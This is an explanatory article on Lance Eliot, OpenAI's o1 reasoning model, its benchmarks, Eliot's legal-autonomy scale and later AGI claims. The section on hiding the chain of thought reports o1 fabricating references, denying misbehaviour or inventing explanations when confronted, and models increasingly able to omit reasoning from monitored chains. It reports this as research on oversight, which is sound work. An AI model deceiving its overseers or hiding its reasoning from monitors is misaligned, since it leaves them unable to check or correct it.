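# Lance Eliot on reasoning models such as OpenAI o1

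## Lance Eliot, the launch of o1 and the record of his columns

Lance Eliot is an AI scientist and consultant who writes a column on artificial intelligence for Forbes. Much of his other work is about AI and the law, particularly how far a machine can carry out legal reasoning. In September 2024 he wrote in the column about o1, a new model from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

o1 belongs to a class of systems that the industry calls reasoning models. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Earlier chatbots could do this too, but mostly when a user asked them to. The change fed a long-running dispute over what such systems can do and whether they bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) closer. AGI means AI that matches people across the whole range of intellectual tasks, and there is no agreed test for it.

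### Eliot's career and column

Most biographies of Eliot are either his own descriptions or author notes on publishers' sites, which share so much wording that he probably supplied them. In *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning* (August 2020), Eliot gave his title as Chief AI Scientist at Techbrium Inc., the company through which he advises law firms about AI. The byline of his article for the Oxford law faculty's blog three months later, *Shedding Light on Artificial Intelligence in the Law via Autonomous Levels* (Eliot, 2020), adds a fellowship at CodeX, Stanford University's centre for legal informatics.

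A profile dated March 10, 2023, in LawNext (2023), a directory of legal technology, lists him as founder and chief executive of Techbrium and still a Stanford Fellow. The profile is labeled "Published by Author". A biography in the National Law Review, which carries a 2025 copyright line, says he "recently served" as a Stanford Fellow, so the fellowship seems to have ended between the two. The same biography describes him as a former professor at the University of Southern California (USC), where he headed an AI lab. It also lists earlier work as a technology executive, a venture capitalist and a partner in a consulting firm, but doesn't give the order of these posts. New Law Journal's undated author page, *Dr Lance Eliot*, also mentions the USC post. Neither biography gives the years he held it or the name of the lab.

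Most people probably know Eliot's work through his Forbes column. His LawNext profile credits the column with more than 6.8 million views, and the later National Law Review biography with more than 8.1 million. Both figures are totals for the whole column, so the readership of any single piece is unknown. Thinkers360's *Lance Eliot*, a profile on a site for business commentators, is the best record of the column's pace and subjects. It lists 25 Forbes pieces from March 24 to June 15, 2022, or about two a week. Nearly all of them concern AI ethics, and all 25 titles mention self-driving cars, including those on toxic training data, children and a United Nations agreement. The column was still running long after the launch of o1, and Eliot was directing listeners to it in the notes to his podcast on self-driving cars as late as August 2, 2026.

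A steadier theme in his legal writing is irritation at inflated claims. In the Oxford article, he complains that vendors and researchers tout a "dizzying array" of legal AI systems and that sorting the good from the bad is arduous. Law Society Gazette's *Dr. Lance Eliot* page lists an opinion piece of August 12, 2020 in which he wanted lawyers to replace the word "robo-lawyer" with a set of levels. He had drawn up a seven-step scale of this kind himself. He still thought the technology was useful. According to the summary of a February 2022 article on Global Legal Post's *Dr Lance Eliot* page, he held that people often exaggerate AI's powers but that lawyers who take it up can help their careers.

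### From predicting text to working in steps

A language model is a program that predicts text. It receives text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. Developers train a model by running it over an enormous quantity of writing and adjusting its internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. A standard model does roughly the same amount of work for each token, whether the token is "the" or the answer to a sum, so it doesn't set aside extra time for harder questions.

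Suppose an archive holds 17 boxes of 24 files each, and a clerk takes away 39 files. How many files remain? A model that answers directly has to give a number without first writing down the product of 17 and 24. It may produce 369, which is right, or a wrong number of about the right size, such as 379. The reader cannot tell from the number alone whether it is correct.

A model that works out 17 × 24 − 39 in steps writes that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, that the two add up to 408, and that 408 − 39 is 369. Each step is easy to predict from the ones before it, because the intermediate results are part of the text from which the model computes the next token. Errors also carry forward. If the model writes 58 for 17 × 4, it can do every later step correctly and still get 359.

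These written steps are called a chain of thought. Before o1, users got one by asking for it. GZERO Media (2024), explaining o1 to general readers five days after the launch, described chain-of-thought prompting as a set of instructions for getting older models to process a question step by step. The best-known instruction was "think step by step". Such a prompt changes the model's input but not the model itself. The model continues in the style of the worked solutions in its training data, which mostly leave out the author's false starts. Prompting could therefore get a model to lay out its steps, but it was a poor way to get one to detect that 58 was wrong.

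Reinforcement learning addresses that weakness by rewarding a model for good results instead of having it copy examples. In the simplest version, the model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, and training then raises the probability of the choices that led to correct answers. In the archive problem, attempts that end in 369 earn the reward and the attempt that ends in 359 does not. If the model writes 58 in one attempt, then rechecks the multiplication, corrects it to 68 and reaches 369, that attempt also earns the reward. Rechecking then becomes slightly more likely, without anyone having to write a demonstration of it. Over a very large number of problems, the model learns to do by default what previously had to be requested in the prompt.

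OpenAI reported this result for o1. According to its launch post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) ("LLMs" are large language models), o1 learned through reinforcement learning to recognise and correct its mistakes, break tricky steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the current one fails. The post leaves out the training problems and how OpenAI scored the attempts, so the archive example illustrates the general method, not how OpenAI trained o1.

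Advice to users soon changed as a result. *Prompting o1*, a lesson on the teaching site DeepLearning.AI, tells people to drop "think step by step" and similar phrases, because the o1 models work out and carry out the steps themselves. It recommends short, direct instructions and an example of the desired result instead of a long explanation. *Prompt Engineering for OpenAI's O1 and O3-mini Reasoning Models* (Agustinmantaras, 2025), a guide on Microsoft's developer blog, likewise says that the newer models spend more time on a complex problem before replying than GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general-purpose model.

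People disputed from the first day whether any of this should be called "reasoning". In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison disliked the term because he thought it had no robust definition for language models, but he accepted it as adequate. GZERO Media asked whether the term was marketing language for more sophisticated pattern-matching. CAUL's *Gen AI legal practice*, an open textbook for lawyers, warns that "thinking" and "reasoning" do not fully describe what happens inside these systems. The definition of a reasoning model given above avoids this dispute because it covers only how developers train the model and what the model then does, so a person can accept that o1 fits the definition and still doubt that it reasons as a lawyer does.

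### The launch and the models that followed

OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024. That day it gave ChatGPT users and a group of trusted developers an early version, o1-preview, and a smaller model, o1-mini, but not the finished o1. OpenAI updated its safety report on the series, the *OpenAI o1 System Card*, on December 5, 2024. In it, OpenAI (2024) again says it used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the models to reason with a chain of thought.

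OpenAI showed results from o1's successor, o3, in December 2024, released the smaller o3-mini in January 2025 and released the full o3 that April. (The CAUL textbook dates o3 to January as well, which is too early for the full model.) Rival laboratories had their own reasoning models by then, including Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By late 2026 the leading laboratories had replaced all of these, and their main models ordinarily worked through steps before answering. Anything that Eliot or anyone else wrote about o1 in September 2024 was therefore about an early reasoning model.

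In a podcast episode recorded on January 29, 2026, Wiblin (2026) recalled that after o1 and o3, forecasts that transformative AGI would arrive soon "swept the AI world" in early 2025. In the second half of that year, the forecasts moved to dates even later than those predicted before reasoning models existed. People who followed the subject closely thus drew opposite conclusions within twelve months, which is a reason to be careful about guessing what a columnist concluded in the week of o1's launch.

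### What survives of Eliot's view of o1

A headline listing credits Eliot with a Forbes column whose title begins "Making Logical Sense Of The Newly Launched OpenAI 'o1' Model". According to the rest of the title, o1 "thinks" longer and keeps its chain of thought hidden. His full argument is not covered here because the text of the column was not available.

A title is weak evidence of an argument, and this one is weaker than most because both of its claims about o1 match what OpenAI itself announced. OpenAI said in its launch post that o1 does better with more time to think, and that it had chosen not to show users the raw chain of thought. The title shows that Eliot noticed these two features, and he presumably explained them. It does not show whether he thought the longer thinking amounted to reasoning, or whether he objected to OpenAI hiding the chain of thought.

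His other titles are a further reason for caution, because they can suggest a much blunter opinion than the columns contain. One 2022 column on the Thinkers360 list has a title describing as a "Shocking Revelation" the idea that training AI to be toxic or biased might be beneficial. The summary describes this idea as "one controversial posture" and adds that such a system could help find other toxic AI.

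Eliot's statements elsewhere are related to the subject but don't address it directly. The closest is from March 18, 2024, six months before o1. In an episode of his podcast *AI & Law*, Eliot predicted that the next advances in AI and law would come from neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks, the pattern-learning systems that include language models, with explicit symbols and rules that a program handles by logic. The episode's title, "Neuro-Symbolic Is The Future For AI And Law", was stronger than its description. In a Forbes column of May 19, 2022, he had already warned against "machine learning myopia", meaning the neglect of this hybrid approach.

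"Making Logical Sense" does not settle what Eliot would have thought of o1. As OpenAI described it, o1 was not a neuro-symbolic system. The language model itself produces the steps as text, and the launch post mentions no separate logic engine that checks them. On that description, o1 made its gains by a different method from the one Eliot had recommended, so he might have been unimpressed. But he might equally have welcomed a model that lays out its steps as a move towards the explicit logic he wanted. His forecast was also about law, and o1's launch results in mathematics and programming prove little about that either way.

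A long list of episode descriptions from Eliot's podcast *AI & Law* includes none that names o1 or reasoning models. The episode he released on September 27, 2024, fifteen days after the launch, was about extra-legal knowledge. On May 12, 2025 he released "Getting AI To Think How Lawyers Think", about efforts to build such AI. Of the titles listed, this one most suggests a discussion of reasoning models, but its one-line description mentions no particular model or method. The episode of April 2, 2026 was about the formal verification of AI legal reasoning. Formal verification normally means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated specification, so Eliot evidently still cared whether anyone could check a machine's legal reasoning. His pieces from February to June 2025 in the newsletter *AI For Mental Health* cover only therapy, scams and states of mind.

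## What longer thinking gave o1, and what OpenAI kept hidden

OpenAI and, later, outside researchers have provided a fair amount of evidence on the two features named in the title of Eliot's column, the longer thinking and the hidden chain of thought. Much of it comes from OpenAI, which had a commercial interest in o1.

### More computation, better answers

In its launch post, OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose with both train-time compute, the amount of reinforcement learning before release, and test-time compute, the computation the model does on each question. Each token takes roughly the same amount of computation, so a model can do more on a hard question by writing a longer chain of thought. A chain of 10,000 tokens takes about a hundred times as much as a chain of 100.

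OpenAI charted both effects on the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. Accuracy rises fairly smoothly in each chart, but the scale for computation is logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplies the computation instead of adding a fixed amount. If doubling the thinking time adds a few points, gaining the next few takes another doubling.

A developer can also use more computation by running the same question many times. With one attempt at each AIME problem, o1 solved 74% on average. When OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, the score rose to 83%. When OpenAI used a scoring function to rank 1,000 attempts, o1 reached 93%, or 13.9 problems out of 15. OpenAI's claim that o1 placed among the top 500 students in the country refers to that last score, though ChatGPT users did not get 1,000 attempts at their questions.

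OpenAI trained o1 further on programming and entered the resulting model in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The model had the same ten hours as the human contestants to solve six problems, with up to 50 submissions for each. It wrote many candidate programs, and a selection procedure picked the 50 to submit. The choice among attempts mattered: the model scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile, while random picks would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection procedure, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal, but human contestants aren't allowed that many submissions. Extra attempts help most when there is a way to identify the good ones, which is easy for a program that passes or fails a set of tests and much harder for a legal opinion.

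OpenAI's appendix lists separate scores for GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1. The main tests besides AIME included GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult questions in physics, chemistry and biology, and contests from the programming site Codeforces. OpenAI simulated these contests and allowed ten submissions.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
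| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| Codeforces rating (percentile) | 808 (11th) | 1,258 (62nd) | 1,673 (89th) |
| GPQA Diamond, one attempt | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, most common of 64 answers | 56.1% | 78.3% | 78.0% |

OpenAI's headline figures come from the last column. The o1-preview that people could actually try at launch solved fewer than half of the AIME problems in one attempt. On GPQA Diamond it was nearly as good as o1, and very slightly better on the 64-answer measure. (OpenAI isn't quite consistent about GPT-4o, which gets 12% on AIME in the body of the post and 9.3% in the appendix.)

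The GPQA gains were also uneven. Between GPT-4o and o1, the one-attempt score rose from 59.5% to 92.8% in physics but only from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology. This is probably because physics questions more often need a derivation or calculation, where written steps help, but OpenAI did not test that explanation. OpenAI also recruited experts with PhDs to answer the same questions, and o1 outscored them. OpenAI added that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects.

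When OpenAI showed human trainers unlabeled answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o, they preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some tasks involving ordinary language. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reports that they still preferred GPT-4o for personal writing. Even in technical work, the difference could be hard to notice. Jason Wei, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1 and whom Willison quotes, said it was "not easy" to find prompts that GPT-4o failed, o1 handled well and he could grade.

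These scores are good evidence that training a model to think for longer worked in 2024, but they are too old to be a good guide to what reasoning models can do at the end of 2026.

### Likely and unlikely answers

A higher score does not show whether a model solves problems differently. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested whether o1's extra training had removed a weakness they had found in earlier language models. Those models did better when the correct answer was a likely string of words, even in tasks where likelihood should make no difference. The team expected this weakness in any system trained mainly to predict text.

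Shift ciphers are the clearest case. The sender moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the recipient moves each one back. The procedure is the same for an ordinary sentence and for a string of words nobody would write, so a short program decodes both perfectly. When McCoy and colleagues tested o1-preview at its default settings, it decoded 92% of the messages in the most probable group and 47% in the least probable. The model also tended to do better on probable examples when it decoded Pig Latin, reversed lists of words, and swapped articles with the words before them. In all four tasks, it tended to use more reasoning tokens on the improbable examples. The researchers couldn't read those tokens, but OpenAI supplied the count, which gave them a second measure of difficulty.

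They then compared common tasks with rare versions of the same tasks. For example, forming an acronym from the first letter of each word is common, and using the second letter is rare. Earlier models did much worse on some of the rare versions. o1-preview did about equally well on both, scoring 100% on the common acronyms and 99.9% on the rare ones, but it used far more tokens on the rare ones. Because scores that high could hide a difference, the team made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list to be sorted began with "i", o1-preview was substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It also did worse on ciphers with a rare shift of 12 places than on those with the common shift of 13, except when the hidden message was highly probable.

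The 47% result shows that o1-preview was not reliably carrying out the procedure, even when it could write as many steps as it chose. Its improvement over earlier models was still large, so the study doesn't show that longer thinking achieved little. A preference for likely text doesn't show that a system isn't reasoning, since a person decoding a cipher by hand would probably also find a sensible sentence easier.

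McCoy and colleagues offer two possible causes. The model may drift towards likely words as it writes each step, or it may favour a line of reasoning because the final answer looks plausible. One remedy they suggest is to add components that don't rely on probability, such as a module that runs Python code. This resembles the neuro-symbolic systems that Eliot had forecast for law, although there is no record of him making the connection.

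### What users saw and what they paid for

People using o1 in ChatGPT saw a summary instead of the raw chain of thought. A separate model, which OpenAI trained to leave out disallowed content, wrote the summary. In a test with o1-preview, only 0.06% of summaries contained disallowed material that was absent from the answer. At launch, developers who used o1 through OpenAI's programming interface could see the number of reasoning tokens but none of the text.

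OpenAI still charged customers for the hidden reasoning tokens at the output rate, which was $60 per million tokens for o1-preview, compared with $15 for GPT-4o. It suggested allowing for about 25,000 reasoning tokens on suitable prompts. A request that used all of them would cost $1.50 for the reasoning alone.

OpenAI still withholds the raw reasoning tokens and bills them as output with its 2026 model GPT-5.5, according to *Reasoning models*, its guide for developers. A sample response in the guide uses 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning, so about 86% of the output charge is for text the customer never sees. If the reasoning uses up the whole token limit, the customer can pay and get no visible answer. Developers can now get a summary of the reasoning, but only if they request it.

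OpenAI also discouraged people from trying to get at the hidden text. In September 2024, Landymore cited reports in *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning* ("Strawberry" was o1's code name) that users had received emails threatening them with loss of access. Some users thought the phrase "reasoning trace" had triggered the warning, and others blamed the word "reasoning" alone. These were guesses on social media, and the actual trigger is unknown.

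### The argument over hiding it

In the launch post, OpenAI explained why it hid the chain of thought. It wanted to be able to monitor the chain, for example to look for signs that a model was manipulating a user. It argued that this would work only if the model was free to write its reasoning unaltered, so OpenAI could not train the chain to follow its policies or please users. It did not want to show users the unfiltered result. It also listed user experience and "competitive advantage", which Willison took to mean that rivals might train their own models on o1's reasoning.

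The safety argument for hiding the chain of thought is better than it may look. A company that shows the chain to millions of people comes under pressure to make it presentable. If it trains the model to write a presentable chain, the model may learn to leave out what a monitor is looking for without behaving any better. Hiding the chain removes much of that pressure. Research also supports the claim that the chain is worth protecting. OpenAI reported in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that reading the chain can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only actions and answers. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and a large group of other AI researchers recommended investing in this kind of monitoring, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

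OpenAI had GPT-4o check about 102,000 of o1-preview's responses to artificial prompts, along with their chains of thought, for signs of deception. According to OpenAI, GPT-4o flagged 180 responses, or 0.17%. In 43 of these, o1-preview had made something up, often a reference to an article or book, and its chain of thought contained evidence that it was doing so. The totals are rough, because the monitor was only 92% accurate on a small set of known cases. Still, a monitor given only the final answers would have had little basis for flagging plausible references.

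But the person who received that list was in the same position, and this is the strongest case against hiding the reasoning. A lawyer about to cite an invented article needs the warning more than OpenAI does. Willison objected as a developer that he could run a complex prompt and not see "key details" of how the model handled it, which he called a big step backwards.

Hiding o1's chain of thought also makes independent checking harder. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly pursue goals of their own, had no access to it when evaluating o1 for OpenAI and had to prompt the model for short summaries of its reasoning. Apollo also found that when confronted about misbehaviour in these tests, o1 usually denied it or invented an explanation, so its summaries were a weak substitute for the original text.

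OpenAI's safety argument requires leaving the chain of thought untrained, but not withholding it from outside evaluators or from developers who accept that it may be unpleasant. Protecting trade secrets better explains why OpenAI withholds it from them. Other companies have made different choices. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on controls for models already in use, Google lets customers view the thinking process in its developer console. Anthropic offers several display settings, but its Fable and Mythos models omit the reasoning by default.

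### Whether the chain shows how the model reached its answer

Both sides of this argument assume that the chain of thought is worth reading. Researchers call a chain faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer, and OpenAI described the faithfulness of o1's chains as an open research question. Outside researchers can study faithfulness only in models whose chains are visible.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, did this with three reasoning models: DeepSeek's R1, a Qwen model from Alibaba and a Gemini model from Google. They asked each model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a cue added, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model switched to D, a separate model judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the cue's influence; merely repeating the professor's opinion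 did not count.

With the professor cue, R1 acknowledged the influence in 59% of its switched answers, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's comparable model without reasoning training. The Gemini and Qwen reasoning models did so in 68% and 47%, and the best non-reasoning model in 13%. The models acknowledged other cues less often. In one test, a black square marked the correct answer in the examples and then a possibly wrong option in the real question. R1 acknowledged following the square 25% of the time. When any of the models changed its answer after the user simply objected, "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", its chain of thought almost never gave the objection as the reason.

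Some of the switches that models didn't attribute to a cue may have had nothing to do with it, since models changed their answers 1% to 5% of the time for no particular reason. But the cues changed 10% to 30% of answers, so chance cannot account for most of the gap. Chua and Evans point out that their tasks were artificial and covered only one aspect of faithfulness. On this evidence, a visible chain of thought from an early reasoning model was much more informative than one from an ordinary chatbot, but a reader who relied on it would still often have missed the real reason for an answer.

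In a further experiment, Chua and Evans asked GPT-4o to score pairs of responses, as a reward model does in training. It strongly preferred responses that did not mention the cue. DeepSeek had trained R1 mainly on whether the final answer was right, without grading the steps, which may be why its chains mentioned the cue more often. The evidence is indirect, because GPT-4o stood in for reward models the researchers could not obtain, but it fits a worry behind OpenAI's decision to hide o1's chains, that training a chain to please people would make it less honest.

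By late 2026 models were also becoming harder to monitor, a separate problem that hiding the chain does not solve. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected. For example, models can now solve harder problems without writing any steps. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, with no written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. For comparison,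 the AIME allows an average of twelve minutes a problem, and o1 needed its long chains to do well on that exam.

Models have also become better at leaving things out of their chains of thought when told to. In March 2026, OpenAI found them surprisingly bad at this and considered it good news for monitoring. By November, Wang, Low and colleagues had traced this ability, and the ability to reason without writing the steps down, to the way OpenAI builds its models (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). Models that predict text better can do more unwritten reasoning, and reinforcement learning can increase models' control over what they write. The team calls both abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

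OpenAI's 2024 argument for keeping the chain hidden depended on the chain being "faithful and legible". If a chain leaves out more of what led to the answer, OpenAI gains less by protecting it from training pressure, and a customer would learn less from seeing it. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or that takes long reasoning to carry out.

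## Eliot's scale of machine reasoning and the question of AGI

Eliot set out his own account of machine reasoning in 2020, four years before o1, in a series of papers on AI and law. The papers are about legal reasoning, not AGI. They centre on a scale of seven levels of autonomy, numbered 0 to 6, that rates how far AI can do legal reasoning without a person. The scale measures independence and breadth rather than test scores, and much of the later dispute over reasoning models and AGI is about breadth.

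### The seven levels of autonomy

Eliot adapted the scale from one for self-driving cars published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. He mainly wanted to guard against inflated claims. He argued that if everyone rated legal software on the same levels, buyers could compare products fairly and spot false claims more easily.

Eliot mainly distinguishes automation from autonomy. Automation helps a person do legal reasoning, while an autonomous system does the reasoning itself, about as well as a person versed in the law. He left AI techniques out of the definitions because the techniques keep changing. Training a model to think for longer therefore moves it up the scale only if the model also needs less help.

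| Level | Name | What it covers | Eliot's view of its status in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Manual, paper-based work | In use |
| 1 | Simple assistance | Word processing, spreadsheets, online legal documents | Widely in use |
| 2 | Advanced assistance | Searches in ordinary language, machine learning that predicts case outcomes | Some in use |
| 3 | Semi-autonomous | Knowledge-based systems and machine learning for legal reasoning, short of autonomy | Mainly prototypes and research |
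| 4 | Domain autonomous | Legal reasoning without a person, within a limited area of law | None yet |
| 5 | Fully autonomous | The same across all areas of law, up to the limits of human intelligence | None yet |
| 6 | Superhuman autonomous | Everything in Level 5, plus reasoning beyond human ability | Indeterminate |

Eliot started with as few levels as possible and tried to justify each addition. Two levels would distinguish machines that do no legal reasoning from those that do some. He added one for full legal reasoning and another above it, in case AI ever surpasses human intelligence. He then separated everyday automation from autonomy, so that people wouldn't confuse them, and split everyday automation into simple and advanced. Level 4 allows for a system that can work alone in only one area of law, much as a self-driving car may drive itself only in certain places or weather. He was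 least comfortable with Level 3. Some people argue that a system is either autonomous or not, and he accepted that a middle category invites misuse, but he thought the grey area was real and that leaving it out would be worse.

Eliot had no measurement that separates Level 1 from Level 2, or Level 2 from Level 3. He relied instead on a test of reasonableness and suggested that a standards body might eventually certify products. He ruled out fractional levels, so a product cannot be at Level 2.5. He also warned that the steps between levels are unequal, and that one law office can have some tasks at Level 0 and others at Level 2. He repeated the levels almost word for word in other papers, including *The Next Era of American Law* (Eliot, 2020).

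### A contract dispute at levels 2, 4 and 5

Suppose a bakery orders an oven for May 1. The supplier delivers it on June 20 and points to a clause that excuses delays outside its control. The bakery wants to know whether it can recover seven weeks of lost sales.

At Level 2, the bakery's lawyer types in a question, and a program finds similar cases and predicts a 65% chance of winning. The lawyer still has to read the clause, decide whether it covers this delay and advise the bakery.

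At Level 4, a system for contract disputes does all of that itself. It reads the contract, asks the bakery for missing facts, applies the law and recommends suing or settling, and no lawyer checks the advice. If the supplier then goes bankrupt, the bakery's chance of getting any money depends on bankruptcy law, which Eliot lists as a separate domain, so the system has to hand the case to someone else. A Level 5 system could continue with the case, and could also advise the bakery on employment and personal injury law if the oven had burned an employee.

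Eliot's 2020 papers do not place reasoning models on the scale, so the placement here is not his. Judging by his examples, a reasoning model belongs at about Level 3 if a lawyer has to check its legal advice, however good the advice is. Lawyers have good reason to check, because OpenAI found invented references in some of o1-preview's answers. The model would reach Level 4 only when it could work in some area of law without that supervision.

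The scale's weakest point is that it sets no minimum size for that area. Eliot conceded that someone could divide the law into subdomains so narrow that autonomy in one would be trivial. A program that only checks whether the bakery complained within a 30-day limit might qualify for Level 4. He left the problem to later research and noted that the scale for self-driving cars has a similar gap. Until someone sets a minimum size, a vendor can make much the same kind of inflated claim that he designed the scale to prevent.

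### The legal singularity

*Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity* (Eliot, 2020) applies the levels to a prediction by the legal scholar Benjamin Alarie. Alarie predicted a "legal singularity", the point at which far more data and much better methods of inference would make legal uncertainty obsolete. The bakery and its supplier might still disagree about when the oven arrived, but once they settled the facts, both would know the legal result.

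Eliot thought that if this happened at all, it might happen in stages. Researchers would try it out at Level 3. It would take hold in separate areas of law at Level 4, cover all of the law at Level 5 and involve superhuman AI at Level 6. He stressed that this was not a forecast, and in his main paper on the levels he neither supported nor denied the idea.

He raised several objections to it. Absolute certainty may be impossible, because it would have to exclude even a trace of doubt. The legal scholar Anthony D'Amato argued that law becomes less certain over time as rules gather exceptions, so AI would have to reverse that tendency. Certainty can also conflict with justice, since a perfectly predictable rule can still produce an unfair result. Another critic, whom Eliot cites as Weber, feared that software trained on past decisions would lock in their biases. Eliot answered that this assumes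 AI stays as limited as the machine learning of 2020, and that a system with human intelligence might detect and overcome the biases. He acknowledged that sceptics regard such answers as relying on a miracle.

The same paper contains his most direct remarks on AGI from this period. Eliot describes AGI as AI that reaches human intelligence, and for his discussion he treats that as enough for a general technological singularity, without requiring superintelligence. He says nobody knows whether such a singularity will happen. He is similarly guarded about law, calling Level 5 "quite a tall order" but conceivable. These were his views in 2020, and reasoning models may have changed them.

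### o3 and Chollet's reply

The AGI question became much less abstract in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 did well on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Because each puzzle has its own rule, remembering earlier answers doesn't help much.

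Earlier language models had done badly on ARC-AGI. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. ARC Prize, the non-profit organisation that runs the test, gave o3 100 puzzles that were not public. With six attempts at each puzzle, the model scored 75.7% at a cost of about $26 per puzzle, compared with roughly $5 for a person. With 1,024 attempts, it scored 87.5% at about $4,560 per puzzle.

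Some people immediately asked whether this was AGI, and Chollet said no. In a reply on X, quoted in Goldman (2024), *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*, he called o3 "a big milestone on the way towards AGI" but said it still failed a fair number of simple tasks. According to the ARC Prize post, o3 might score under 30% on the next version of the test, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. The post's standard for AGI is that people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI.

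Chollet did think that reasoning models had changed something basic. He compared an ordinary language model to a store of small programs. A prompt retrieves one of them, which works well until a task needs a program that isn't in the store. He guessed that o3 searches through many possible chains of thought to assemble a new program, written in words, for the task. But words can't be run and tested like computer code, so another model has to evaluate them, and its evaluations may be unreliable on unfamiliar problems.

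The 87.5% is good evidence that o3 could adapt to new puzzles of a familiar kind, but much weaker evidence of AGI. OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. A large combination of low-compute competition programs could also score 81% on a private set of puzzles, and nobody would call that AGI. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version from the one ARC Prize tested.

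### Where answers are cheap to check

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explained why reasoning models might make fast progress in some subjects and slow progress in others. Reinforcement learning works best when a developer can easily check a very large number of attempts. A computer can check a formal proof automatically, but checking whether a robot has put a dish in a dishwasher takes minutes per attempt, so the robot gets far less feedback.

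Epoch AI expected the models to do best on tasks where their training text contains plenty of relevant knowledge and the results are easy to check. It gave AI about a 3 in 5 chance of being better than top human mathematicians at proving arbitrary theorems by the end of 2027. It also thought that most economically valuable work fails at least one of these conditions, and gave video editing as an example. Instructions for the software are easy to find, but there is little text on what makes one cut better than another, and a person has to spend time judging each cut.

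This argument is stronger on the order in which abilities arrive than on whether the later ones arrive at all. Developers may find cheaper ways to check work, or skills learned in mathematics may carry over to other subjects. In law, it is hard to say how easily work can be checked. Epoch AI thought reasoning models could greatly improve legal writing, because readers can often recognise a good argument without a formal test. But advice to the bakery can read well and still be wrong, and the bakery may not find out until a court rules months later.

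### GPT-6 Astra and the claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September 2026. Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X: "From ChatGPT to o1 to Astra in 4 years. AGI has arrived." Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* printed the full post, in which Huang was advertising his company's products as well as judging the model: he also pointed out that OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's processors and that 400,000 more were coming online.

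Huang had announced AGI before. According to Fortune (2026), the podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him when AI would be able to start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang answered, "I think we've achieved AGI", and added that the company would not have to keep that value forever. Fox Business reports another definition from Huang and Nvidia, under which AGI means top-tier scores on professional and standardised tests. A system could meet either of these standards without meeting the other.

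Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that it was not unreasonable to feel "we are now in the AGI era". He also said that he personally thought "we're there", according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). But in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise. OpenAI's definition requires highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Epoch AI expected reasoning models to lag in a similar kind of work.

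The AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, pointed out that neither Huang's statement nor Brockman's gave a definition, a test or a threshold. It therefore assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. Some of the evidence came from earlier GPT models, and nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the proposed abilities. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed one of the more demanding tests. It has ten very different tasks, and they consider success at eight strong evidence of generality. A test like that is a better way to judge whether a system is AGI than a high score in any single subject.

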